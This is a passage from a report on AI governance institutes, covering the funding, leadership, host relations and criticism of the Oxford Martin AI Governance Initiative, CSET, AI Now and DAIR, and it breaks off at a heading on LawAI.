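Two years after GovAI left Oxford, the university started another AI governance group. The Oxford Martin School, an early funder of FHI, announced the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on 4 September 2023, alongside programmes on climate policy and critical metals. The initiative's researchers would anticipate risks from AI and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation, according to the school's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023).

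FHI closed seven months later, so Oxford was moving its AI governance work to another part of the university rather than giving it up. In its statement on the closure, the university predicted that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would continue to work in the field. *Daily Nous*, a blog for philosophers, published the statement, and *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) reproduces it.

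The Initiative began small. Within weeks of the launch, the school was looking for a programme manager to run the Initiative's daily operations, website, newsletter and social media, and to search for funders and help write proposals. Oxford Martin School's *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative* offered a three-year fixed term. The manager would report to the Initiative's co-director and also to the school's head of administration and finance, whose role gave the school a direct view of the group's administration from the beginning.

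In March 2025, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, Good Ventures gave the university a larger grant of £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years for a programme in technical AI governance. This is technical research that helps people govern AI, such as developing ways to test whether a system is dangerous. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* specifies that the money is for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. The main funder of FHI and GovAI was therefore willing to fund Oxford again a year after the university closed FHI.

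The largest grants whose size and length are both public compare as follows:

| Group | Funder | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCFI | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million | 10 years | £1.0 million |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1.6 million | 3 years | $0.5 million |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Open Philanthropy | £4.3 million | 4 years | £1.1 million |
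| FHI, for comparison | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.4 million | 3 years | up to £4.5 million |

Robert Trager, an international relations specialist, leads the Initiative with Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. Trager is also a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and the international governance lead at GovAI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, listed the same three posts when it thanked him in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

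Oxford did not allow Dafoe to combine his university post with one at DeepMind, but Trager is a director there and has a second post elsewhere. The university evidently has no general objection to such an arrangement. In Dafoe's case, it may have objected to an AI company as the other employer, or to the time the second job would take, but it has not explained the difference. Trager's two posts also keep the Initiative close to GovAI, although no one controls both organisations.

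Toby Ord, who had been at FHI for most of its life, moved to the Initiative, also at Oxford. He is a senior researcher there, working on humanity's long-term future and on how to balance the risks of AI against its benefits, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*. OxTalks lists him alongside Trager and other members at the Initiative's annual social event in November 2025.

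By 2026 the Initiative was publishing on both politics and engineering. That year it published a proposal for taxing AI use, a plan for several countries to develop advanced AI together, and a method for generating environments to test whether AI systems behave dangerously. According to the Oxford Martin School, its researchers also told members of Parliament that Britain could not count on continued access to the world's most advanced AI systems.

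### The Institute for Ethics in AI and the Faculty of Philosophy

The Faculty of Philosophy gained a new institute while it was restricting FHI. Oxford announced the Institute for Ethics in AI, which is part of the faculty, in June 2019 after a donation from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone. The institute launched in February 2021, a few months after FHI's hiring freeze began.

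The faculty gave the institute more traditional posts than FHI had. Its first team included two associate professors of philosophy, Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown, who would also teach undergraduates as tutorial fellows at Hertford College and Jesus College, a familiar duty for Oxford philosophers. One of the institute's two postdoctoral researchers, Carina Prunkl, came from FHI, according to the Faculty of Philosophy's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*.

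These appointments rule out some explanations of the freeze. The faculty did not object to research on AI as such, or to large gifts from rich donors. It was willing to employ someone from FHI, and it could handle new appointments when it wanted to.

The different treatment of the two institutes doesn't show that the faculty was hostile to FHI's ideas. The new institute differed from FHI in its subject, donor, size and the kind of people it hired, and it had no history of quarrels with the administrators. Any of these could explain the different treatment. Setting up one institute may also have left the faculty's small staff with less time for the other, but nobody involved has publicly described such a trade-off.

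Another account also suggests that FHI closed because of its relationship with Oxford more than its ideas. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, had taken part in a review of FHI's position in Oxford before the 2023 scandal over Bostrom's email. The commenter described FHI's relations with the faculty and university as "already highly dysfunctional" by then. The faculty could work well with the Institute for Ethics in AI, whose posts and habits matched its own, but we can only guess whether it could have worked with a better-behaved FHI.

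Schwarzman has continued to support the institute through his foundation, which funded a five-year fellowship programme launched in March 2025 (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Revolutionising AI Ethics*). The first fellows named by the University of Oxford (2025) included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; the legal scholar Cass Sunstein; and Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. If the programme runs for its full term, the institute will have money for it until about 2030 and, like FHI, a single main donor.

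### What a university gives and what it costs

The clearest advantage of staying inside a university is being able to award degrees. GovAI can train more than a hundred fellows a year but can't award them a master's or a doctorate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers doctoral studentships in technical AI governance, which it calls the first of their kind, and the Cambridge institute has both master's and doctoral students. Students also stay longer than the three months of a GovAI fellowship, so supervisors have time to teach them how to do research.

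Groups in universities also value the university's reputation. CSER's founders set out to use Cambridge's, and the centre reports that governments, the United Nations and leading technology companies have asked for its advice. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits the Initiative with "academic credibility" and says its affiliates hold senior roles at the EU AI Office and the British government's AI institute. Both accounts are publicity, and neither offers a way to measure influence. GovAI has kept similar ties with officials since it left Oxford, so a university's name is useful but not essential.

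The host's administrative support is a less visible benefit. The Initiative's programme manager could rely on the Oxford Martin School for help with computing, staffing, events, grants and accounts, whereas GovAI has had to hire its own people for such work. This support saves a small group a good deal, as long as the host has time and is willing to help.

University groups write much less about what they lose, perhaps because their public accounts are also advertisements to donors and students. Ó hÉigeartaigh has been more open about who had control at CSER. When he took charge of its daily work, he was far from being a professor and answered to a senior board made up mostly of professors from other fields. He later reflected that someone who wanted to carry out their own vision would have done better to become a professor first and then start something smaller. Bostrom had more freedom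 at Oxford to choose FHI's direction.

Hiring is slower and less certain in a university, partly because several people must agree to it. Fixed-term contracts add to the uncertainty. In autumn 2023 the Oxford Martin School advertised a three-year job for a programme manager. The original term ends about now, while the Open Philanthropy grant runs until 2029.

New degrees take even longer to set up. In *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc*, Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations announced a one-year master's in law, governance and AI, which it will run with the Faculty of Law. The first students will start in the 2027–28 academic year, more than a decade after Dafoe formed his group at Yale.

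## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in early 2019 in the Walsh School of Foreign Service at Georgetown University in Washington. It was also part of a new university initiative on technology and society, according to Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019). In less than three years, CSET grew larger than any AI policy group Cambridge or Oxford had ever had. Like FHI, it is not legally separate from its university, but it works as a think tank, and its staff write mainly for officials.

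### A $55 million start

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the centre. That is $11 million a year, about seven times what CEA estimated the whole field had spent in 2016. Open Philanthropy explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that the sum was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Before that he had worked in global health for many years. Open Philanthropy's staff spoke off the record about him with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that these people respected him. The staff also believed that he broadly shared their interest in cost-effective ways of doing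 good.

Matheny's first team included William Hannas, who had analysed Chinese science for the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer, who had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, came from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and had earlier worked at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked for Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate.

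Open Philanthropy based much of its case on *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig argued that national security officials focus too much on having better technology than their rivals. A country that leads in AI can still suffer an accident, get caught in an arms race, or face a rival that strikes first for fear of losing its weapons. Open Philanthropy thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly would worsen these dangers, and that well-advised officials would be more likely to notice them.

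Open Philanthropy listed several ways its grant could fail. Useful advice might be impossible while advanced AI was so poorly understood, and a prominent think tank might provoke harmful regulation too early. The grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and if he left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.

Matheny left about two years later and held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021. Murdick took over at CSET. Open Philanthropy continued to support the center after its founding director left, recommending another $38.92 million in August 2021. GovAI, by contrast, lost its place at Oxford after Dafoe changed jobs.

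CSET's largest grants with published terms, and a smaller recent one, are these:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | 5 years | Launch |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | not given | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million | 3 years | General support |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3 million | 3 years | Research on AI and cybersecurity |
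| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | 1 year | General support |

The three awards from Open Philanthropy total $101.92 million. CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million rather than $38.92 million, and the difference is unexplained. Press accounts that give a total of $97 million seem to add $42 million to the first grant and leave out the $8 million award, which Good Ventures lists as additional money for work on security and AI.

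### Data analysts beside policy researchers

CSET's analysis team does most of the research, and a separate data team collects and maintains much of the evidence. The data team's Map of Science groups research papers into clusters to show which subjects are growing. Its Supply Chain Explorer shows where China has learned to make semiconductors for itself and where the United States still leads. Staff who can read Chinese use both the research-paper data and the supply-chain data.

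CSET explains in its *Funding Policy* that its topics come partly from policymakers' questions and partly from gaps that its own staff notice. In the centre's announcement of the 2021 grant, Murdick credited this freedom to the form of the funding, which he said let researchers pursue the most important subjects without being tied to "short-term project deliverables". Dafoe had wanted something similar from general support.

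The staff publish policy briefs, short explainers and newspaper articles as well as longer studies. By the time of the 2021 grant, they had produced more than 120 reports. More than 70 Georgetown students had helped as research assistants, according to *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* in The Hoya, the student newspaper. CSET also gives grants for technical research, including a Stanford study of how to measure the reliability of machine-learning systems.

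Its researchers began testifying almost at once. In June 2019 Toner appeared before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, as did GovAI's Jeffrey Ding. Toner's CSET staff page also lists testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025 and to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. Hannas told senators in July 2025 how China acquires foreign technology from small businesses.

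The people CSET trains may be a more important product than its testimony. One of its original goals was to prepare staff and students for policy jobs, and by 2021 its alumni worked at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. CSET also reported that the White House, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on AI had cited its research. Citation by the commission is weak evidence of independent demand, since Matheny was a commissioner.

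### From Chinese contracts to congressional oversight

CSET's work on Chinese military purchasing shows how a dataset can reach policymakers. "Military-civil fusion" is China's policy of using civilian companies and researchers to build up its armed forces. American officials wanted to know how far this had gone, because chips and software sold to a Chinese company might end up with the military.

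CSET had already used purchasing records from April to November 2020 to compare what the American and Chinese militaries were buying. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025, it examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards and identified the suppliers. CSET found that the People's Liberation Army was buying from newer vendors as well as its traditional state-owned contractors. Two CSET researchers, Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, then argued in *Foreign Policy* that military-civil fusion had become a reality.

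*The Wall Street Journal* covered the report as an exclusive. CSET also centered a conference on it, where John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave a keynote speech. According to CSET's annual report for 2025, the study informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China.

The claim about that last step comes from CSET itself, which doesn't name a hearing, letter or vote that the study changed. The press coverage and Moolenaar's speech are easier to confirm, but a chairman already worried about Chinese technology may have welcomed the findings because they supported his position. The data also probably leave out the most secret purchases, which an army is unlikely to advertise. In 2026 CSET began a second series, based on the same records, about what the Chinese military wants to buy.

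### Why Georgetown was an easier host

There is no public record of CSET facing a hiring freeze like FHI's. This is imperfect evidence that CSET and Georgetown have worked well together, because most accounts come from the two institutions, and FHI's quarrels with Oxford became widely known only after it closed. Still, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021, and it would have struggled to hire them so quickly if Georgetown had been slow to approve posts and issue contracts.

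Georgetown's School of Foreign Service praised CSET more warmly in public than Oxford's philosophers ever praised FHI. Joel Hellman, the school's dean, told The Hoya that the school was "excited to welcome CSET" because the centre studied issues the school considered critical for the future. In the 2021 announcement, he said that CSET had helped the school fulfil its historic mission.

This match very likely reduced friction, although this is an inference. Former officials who write short reports on China fit in easily at a school that trains diplomats, and they give its students useful work. FHI's staff and aims never suited a philosophy faculty as well.

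CSET also has close ties to government. In a launch announcement quoted by Dataversity, Georgetown promised the new centre its "extensive networks in security policy". The university lent staff to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Matheny used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

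Arrangements like this probably gave Georgetown a reason to value CSET, though nobody involved has said so. They are a better explanation for the centre's influence in Washington than for its good relations with the university.

The size of the first grant can't be the whole explanation either, because FHI's much smaller 2018 award strained its relations with Oxford. The timing may have mattered more. Georgetown knew from the start that it was creating a large centre with five years of funding, and CSET's founding team included a director of operations, Tessa Baker. FHI was thirteen years old when its largest award arrived, and it still operated like a small group. No published account from Georgetown confirms that the university planned its administration around the grant, so this too is inference.

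### One donor and a major voice

CSET's dependence on Open Philanthropy attracted little criticism until AI became a prominent subject in Congress. In a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely". Open Philanthropy also paid for AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including CSET, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, was a former CSET researcher.

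The critics Bordelon quoted feared that one donor's priorities would crowd out other concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would focus on speculative dangers and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-authored the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress might adopt policies without knowing about the advisers' conflicts of interest. "It's all kind of hidden," he said. This was fairer as a criticism of the congressional fellows than of CSET, whose main donor announced its grant at the launch.

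Baker, by then CSET's spokesperson, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. But she told Bordelon that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms that AI was already causing. CSET's written policy partly supports her account. Staff must disclose outside interests, which managers record in an internal register and review twice a year. Anyone with a conflict may have to withdraw from a project. The policy also says that CSET does not "advocate for policies", although its publications may include researchers' judgements about which actions would improve security.

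This reply covers editorial control but not the choice of leaders. A donor that chooses a director whose outlook it shares has little need to edit his reports. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because it shared his outlook, and one of its former analysts became his director of strategy. The donor also decides whether to renew its support. Baker herself told The Hoya in 2021 that the donor's trust in CSET to pursue the mission set out in the grant agreement was "pretty fundamental" to expanding the grant.

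*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, claimed that CSET had in effect directed the October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argued that senior White House officials had come from CSET, where they had already written and spoken about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

Buchanan helped develop the chip restrictions, and the news site Semafor called him one of their "key architects". Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that borrowed AI specialists might be serving their organisations' funders. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, invested in the AI company Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

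Buchanan replied that he had obeyed the law and the government's ethics rules, and that nobody outside the White House had directed his work. The Washington Examiner conceded that his ties to CSET do not show that it or its donors dictated his views. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, four months before the restrictions appeared, which also complicates a simple account of control, though officials may well have been drafting them before he left.

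Bordelon's sources thought the donor was drawing attention to distant catastrophes, whereas Jacobin said it was encouraging rivalry with China. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly to discourage a single-minded race for superiority, so if CSET did make American policy more hawkish, it was not simply doing what its donor said it wanted. The more defensible objection is that $100 million from one source gave a particular group of experts far more influence than they would otherwise have had. The best answer to that would be a wider range of donors, since editorial independence does not address it.

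### New leadership and a changing list of donors

Murdick stepped down after nearly five years, and Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim when she testified in April 2026, but by August CSET's website listed her as executive director. Cara LaPointe, who had led strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy, became director of analysis, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*. In October 2025 CSET added a six-member advisory board that includes Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce.

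Toner described a "50-person team" in *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice in the AI Safety Debate*, a Fast Company interview that CSET excerpted. CSET is therefore about the size it was in 2021, while GovAI has grown from about ten people to 60. After reviewing its strategy, CSET chose four priorities: the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, scientific data, and the governance of the most advanced AI. In September 2026, CSET was advertising for someone to lead the national security work (*National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*).

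CSET's sources of funding have changed more than its size. Open Philanthropy is the only donor above $10 million on the cumulative list in CSET's funding policy, but it does not appear among the donors for 2025 under its old or new name. The two largest donors that year were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia gave smaller amounts, as did Danzig, whose report had helped to justify the founding grant.

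CSET reports the gifts it receives only as ranges, and the minimums for 2025 total about $2.4 million. GovAI, with 40 staff, spent $11.9 million that year. If CSET's costs are at all similar, its two largest donors must have given far more than the minimum, or it was still spending money from earlier grants. CSET had expected the 2021 award to last through 2025, which would make 2026 its first year without the founding donor's money.

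## The AI Now Institute: from New York University to independence

The AI Now Institute opened at New York University (NYU) in November 2017 to study how AI affects people in courts, hospitals, schools and workplaces. It left the university in 2022, worked under a fiscal sponsor for about three years and then became a separate charity, much as GovAI had done after leaving Oxford. But AI Now's researchers worry more about discrimination, surveillance and corporate power than about catastrophe, and most of the institute's money has come from foundations other than GovAI's funders.

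### Founders from Google and Microsoft

AI Now grew out of a symposium that the Obama White House's science office started in 2016. According to Wikipedia's *AI Now Institute*, its leaders were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research Group. They focused on the near-term effects of AI on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. In 2017 they launched the institute at NYU, where both joined the engineering school's faculty.

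Crawford and Whittaker kept their jobs at Microsoft and Google. *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, the announcement from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, lists those jobs alongside their new posts. Four years later, Oxford would not let Dafoe combine a university post with one at DeepMind, so universities evidently differed on whether to allow such dual appointments.

Six NYU schools, including law, business and engineering, were to support the institute, though the news site Quartz counted eight. FHI, by contrast, had answered to a single faculty, but both institutes were legally part of their universities. The Ford Foundation named NYU as the grantee when it approved $250,000 in October 2017 for a post at AI Now to guide research on civil rights.

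The founders told Quartz that they planned to hire slightly fewer than 100 researchers. The largest of AI Now's early grants with public terms would have paid for only a few of them. Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* records this grant as $1.5 million over 44 months, or about $409,000 a year. Luminate is a philanthropic organisation founded by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

Technology companies contributed too. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute* lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among the former funders, citing AI Now's website in 2024, but gives no amounts or dates. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman sat on the advisory board, along with a justice of the California Supreme Court and the president of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. Companies that made AI therefore supplied the institute's founders, an adviser and some of its money, but it also had a partnership with the American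 Civil Liberties Union and grants from several large foundations.

### Leaving in two steps

The AI Now Institute dates its independence to mid-2022, but its funding arrangements had begun to change slightly earlier. In April 2022 the Ford Foundation approved $170,000 for AI Now's work from March onwards and paid it through Aspiration, a nonprofit that supports technology projects. Aspiration was AI Now's fiscal sponsor for the next three years.

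AI Now does not explain on its website why it left NYU, and NYU does not appear to have given a reason either. The early grants had probably run out by then. Ford's ended in August 2020, and Luminate's would have ended by August 2021 if its term began in 2017. The institute's leaders had also taken on other work. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, appointed Whittaker and two colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, to advise it on AI. Either could have prompted a change, but neither required AI Now to leave NYU.

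AI Now may also have left NYU because it wanted to refuse company money. It mentions its independence and its refusal of corporate donations in the same sentence on its website, which suggests a connection. But a university centre can also turn down gifts. InfluenceWatch does not date the money from Microsoft Research and DeepMind, so AI Now may have stopped accepting company money while it was still at NYU. Leaving would have made a bigger difference if the founders objected to NYU's own ties to companies, but they have not said publicly that they did.

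AI Now became a separate charity in 2025. The American tax authorities recognised AI Now Institute Inc as a 501(c)(3) in June, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile in a directory of nonprofits. The change took some months to complete, and in November the AI Now Institute still described itself on its website as a project of Aspiration. Ford's grants show the successive hosts:

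| Grant period | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to August 2020 | New York University | $250,000 | A post on civil rights |
| March 2022 to February 2023 | Aspiration | $170,000 | Core support |
| February 2023 to March 2025 | Aspiration | $575,000 | Core support |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | AI Now Institute Inc | $1,015,000 | General support and strengthening the organisation |
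| November 2025 to October 2026 | AI Now Institute Inc | $367,500 | General support |

The Ford Foundation increased its support for AI Now in 2024, while Aspiration was still the sponsor. Ford's two grants to the new charity total $1,382,500, more than the three earlier grants combined ($995,000). The larger dates from November 2025, and the smaller is recorded in Ford's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*. Ford also lists a two-year grant to Aspiration from February 2025 with an amount of $0. Ford may have cancelled it to pay the new charity directly, but the entry includes no reason. The money for strengthening the organisation arrived just as AI Now was taking over its sponsor's legal and administrative work, so it probably paid for some of that work.

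In February 2026 the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Team Updates* announced the charity's first board of directors: the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the journalist Karen Hao and the legal scholar Veena Dubal. All three had advised or supported the institute for years. GovAI, by contrast, had vetted dozens of candidates before it chose new directors. AI Now's directors already knew the institute well, but their long ties to it may make them slower to challenge its leaders.

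Both founders had stepped back by then. According to InfluenceWatch, Crawford was no longer active at AI Now by June 2024, while Whittaker, now president of the messaging app Signal, remained its chief adviser. Kak joined in 2019 after working on policy at Mozilla and, according to InfluenceWatch, began leading the institute in September 2022, shortly after it left NYU. In late 2023 the press called her executive director and Myers West managing director. They are now co-executive directors.

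AI Now listed 14 people in November 2025 and 21 a year later, counting fellows and advisers, still far fewer than the hundred or so researchers its founders imagined. Only two of the 21 have titles in operations or communications, so a separate charity doesn't always need a large administration. GovAI, with about three times as many people, has 22 in support roles.

The institute says that its foundation money generally supports its broad goals rather than particular projects, and that funders do not influence its findings. Some grants have been earmarked, however, beginning with Ford's for one civil rights post. AI Now also leaves room to change its ban on company money, writing that it does not "currently" take such donations, the same word that GovAI used in its conflict-of-interest policy.

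### From biased data to the power of companies

In 2017 AI Now had four themes: bias and inclusion, labour and automation, rights and liberties, and the safety of critical infrastructure. A researcher might ask whether biased data led a hiring program to reject women, or whether a hospital could rely on a diagnostic system. Quartz reported that the institute had outlined many of these problems in its annual report and would explore them more fully. In the *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) credited the experts at that year's symposium with informing their recommendations.

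At that time, the founders hoped to work with engineers. Whittaker told Quartz that part of the job was "talking to the people who build the systems" about their practices and assumptions. Crawford thought the industry had put so much money and energy into speeding up AI that it had neglected social and ethical questions. On this view, companies could fix many of the problems once they understood them.

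By 2023 AI Now had shifted its attention to technology companies. Its *2023 Landscape* report, which InfluenceWatch summarises, described the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry as one of the most difficult challenges of the time. It proposed that companies should have to show that their products do no harm, instead of leaving regulators to prove that they do. It also called on governments to enforce competition law, limit data collection, restrict worker surveillance and use stronger tools than audits. AI Now still addressed discrimination and poor working conditions, but it now treated them largely as results of unchecked corporate power.

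AI Now's recent work is more practical and more openly political. According to the institute, a "People's AI Action Plan" appeared in July 2025 as a counterweight to the Trump administration's AI plan. That December, AI Now brought organisers together to discuss how to stop data centre expansion, and in September 2026 it was seeking a researcher with land-use expertise. Its staff testified to committees of both houses of Congress in June 2026. That October, it co-hosted an event at which New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that officials should hold AI companies accountable.

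AI Now calls itself a policy research institute that looks for "actionable policy windows", so it has become more like a think tank, as GovAI has. Independence may have made campaigning easier, but it can't explain the whole change. New leaders took over in the same year, and several had just worked with a regulator. ChatGPT also soon made AI a subject for legislators.

AI Now refused company money but still drew suspicion about its donors. According to InfluenceWatch, the conservative *Daily Wire* accused a network of groups with Omidyar funding, including AI Now, of placing people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. *Politico* had reported similar worries about Open Philanthropy's support for CSET and for congressional fellows. In both cases critics could point to real appointments, but shared funding does not show that a donor directed what the appointees did.

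### The Distributed AI Research Institute

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru wanted to avoid both companies and universities from the start. She had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the difficulty of finding bias in them. Brown reported in *Ex-Google researcher* that Google told her to withdraw the paper from a conference or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru refused to do either without a fuller explanation. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

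A year later, on 2 December 2021, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its staff would study the effects of AI in their own communities instead of moving to Silicon Valley. Researchers in South Africa, for instance, used computer vision and satellite images to examine how apartheid still shapes where people live. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) reported that the analysis suggested developers had turned most of the vacant land in one densely populated poor area into homes for wealthy people between 2011 and 2017.

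Gebru believed that a company would tolerate research on ethics only until it threatened something important to the business. Universities seemed little better to her. She told an MIT conference that in her experience academia suffered from gatekeeping and harassment, and did not reward long-term research. She also cited a study comparing technology companies' funding of academics with that of the tobacco industry. At a summit organised by Women in AI Ethics and covered in TNW's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021), she said elite universities were "so intertwined" with technology companies that their incentives ruled out the work she wanted to do.

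DAIR still needed a legal host, so it began as a project of the American nonprofit Code for Science and Society, as *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S* announced. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that it would later become a separate charity. DAIR started with $3.7 million, and in *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) it thanked the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation also funded DAIR through its host nonprofit.

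The Ford Foundation approved $1 million of DAIR's starting money in October 2021 and added $1.1 million in 2023, both through DAIR's sponsor. Ford Foundation's *General Support* records $1.25 million paid directly to DAIR from January 2025, so DAIR probably left its sponsor at about that time. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists a direct grant of $800,000 the same year.

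Gebru was not satisfied with relying on foundations either. She wrote in *The Guardian* that the leaders of big technology companies also "control big philanthropy", and that offending a potential funder could cost her colleagues their jobs as well as her own. DAIR therefore planned to earn part of its income by advising organisations on AI ethics. This would spread the risk, although clients could take offence just as easily. The plan does not seem to have advanced far, because DAIR writes on its website that it is still working out whether it can provide any services.

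### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Researchers at AI Now and DAIR object to how institutions that study catastrophic risk portray AI, as well as to their choice of topics. Gebru argued when she launched DAIR that people had raised AI "to a superhuman level", which made it seem inevitable and beyond human control. If the public accepts that picture, it may stop asking whether a company should build a particular system. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, said in comments collected by the institute that AI's poor reliability in life-or-death settings was a much greater concern than the threat of extinction.

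The critics also fear that attention to extreme risk helps the largest companies. Kak was one of the few civil society representatives at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The AI Now Institute quotes her warning that governments risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Officials decide whose experts to invite, and they can find a rich institute with staff near government more easily than a community group. Deborah Raji had a similar worry about the advisers that Open Philanthropy funded in Congress.

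Dafoe's 2018 research agenda contains much of the case for studying extreme risk. He argued that nobody has much incentive to pay for such work. If so, a separate institution with a patient donor is one way to fund it. He also counted dictatorship among the routes to catastrophe, so he did not treat misuse of power as a distraction. CSET replied more narrowly to its critics in 2023, saying that some of its researchers emphasised present harms.

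Khlaaf's point about reliability is strong where people already use AI to make important decisions, because researchers can observe the failures, but it does not show that the extreme risks are small. Even a modest chance of catastrophe within a few decades would be a reason to prepare now, though people who think a catastrophe very unlikely will see that as a waste of scarce expertise. Evidence about biased hiring software cannot settle this disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is.

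The two kinds of work may compete less for money than has been argued. Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations, plans more than $500 million of investment over five years, some of it in the arts and education. Ten founding partners, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, share in its pooled fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for AI Now and DAIR. Few of these donors have been major funders of GovAI or FHI, so a grant to one side usually does not take money from the other. The two sides compete more directly for officials' time, because seats at summits are limited.

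The two communities agree that AI companies should not judge their own safety. In a newspaper article in September 2026, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. GovAI's researchers had proposed a British regulator for advanced AI in 2025. Myers West told *Nature* in 2023 that the push to retain dominance was producing "toxic competition". Dafoe had a similar fear, that companies in a race would neglect safety. In 2025 AI Now published Khlaaf's report on how weaker safety frameworks could endanger national security, and GovAI criticised companies' rules for relaxing their safeguards.

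AI Now and GovAI differ more over how much power outsiders should have. AI Now wants companies to prove that their products are harmless and has called for stronger measures than audits, whereas GovAI studies the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves and advises some of those companies. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using detailed tests of the kind GovAI studies and refusing permission to companies that fail them. The subjects these institutions study are also converging. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for AI Now to expand its work on AI and national security, which CSET has studied since it opened in 2019.

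## Institutes that began under nonprofit sponsors: LawAI, IAPS and Epoch AI

AI Now turned to a fiscal sponsor after it left a university, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, started under one. Their sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also works on animal welfare and global health. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also developed outside any university, although academic lawyers founded it. Its leaders name no sponsor in their account of its origins, so it may have been a separate legal entity from early on.

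### LawAI and its change of subject
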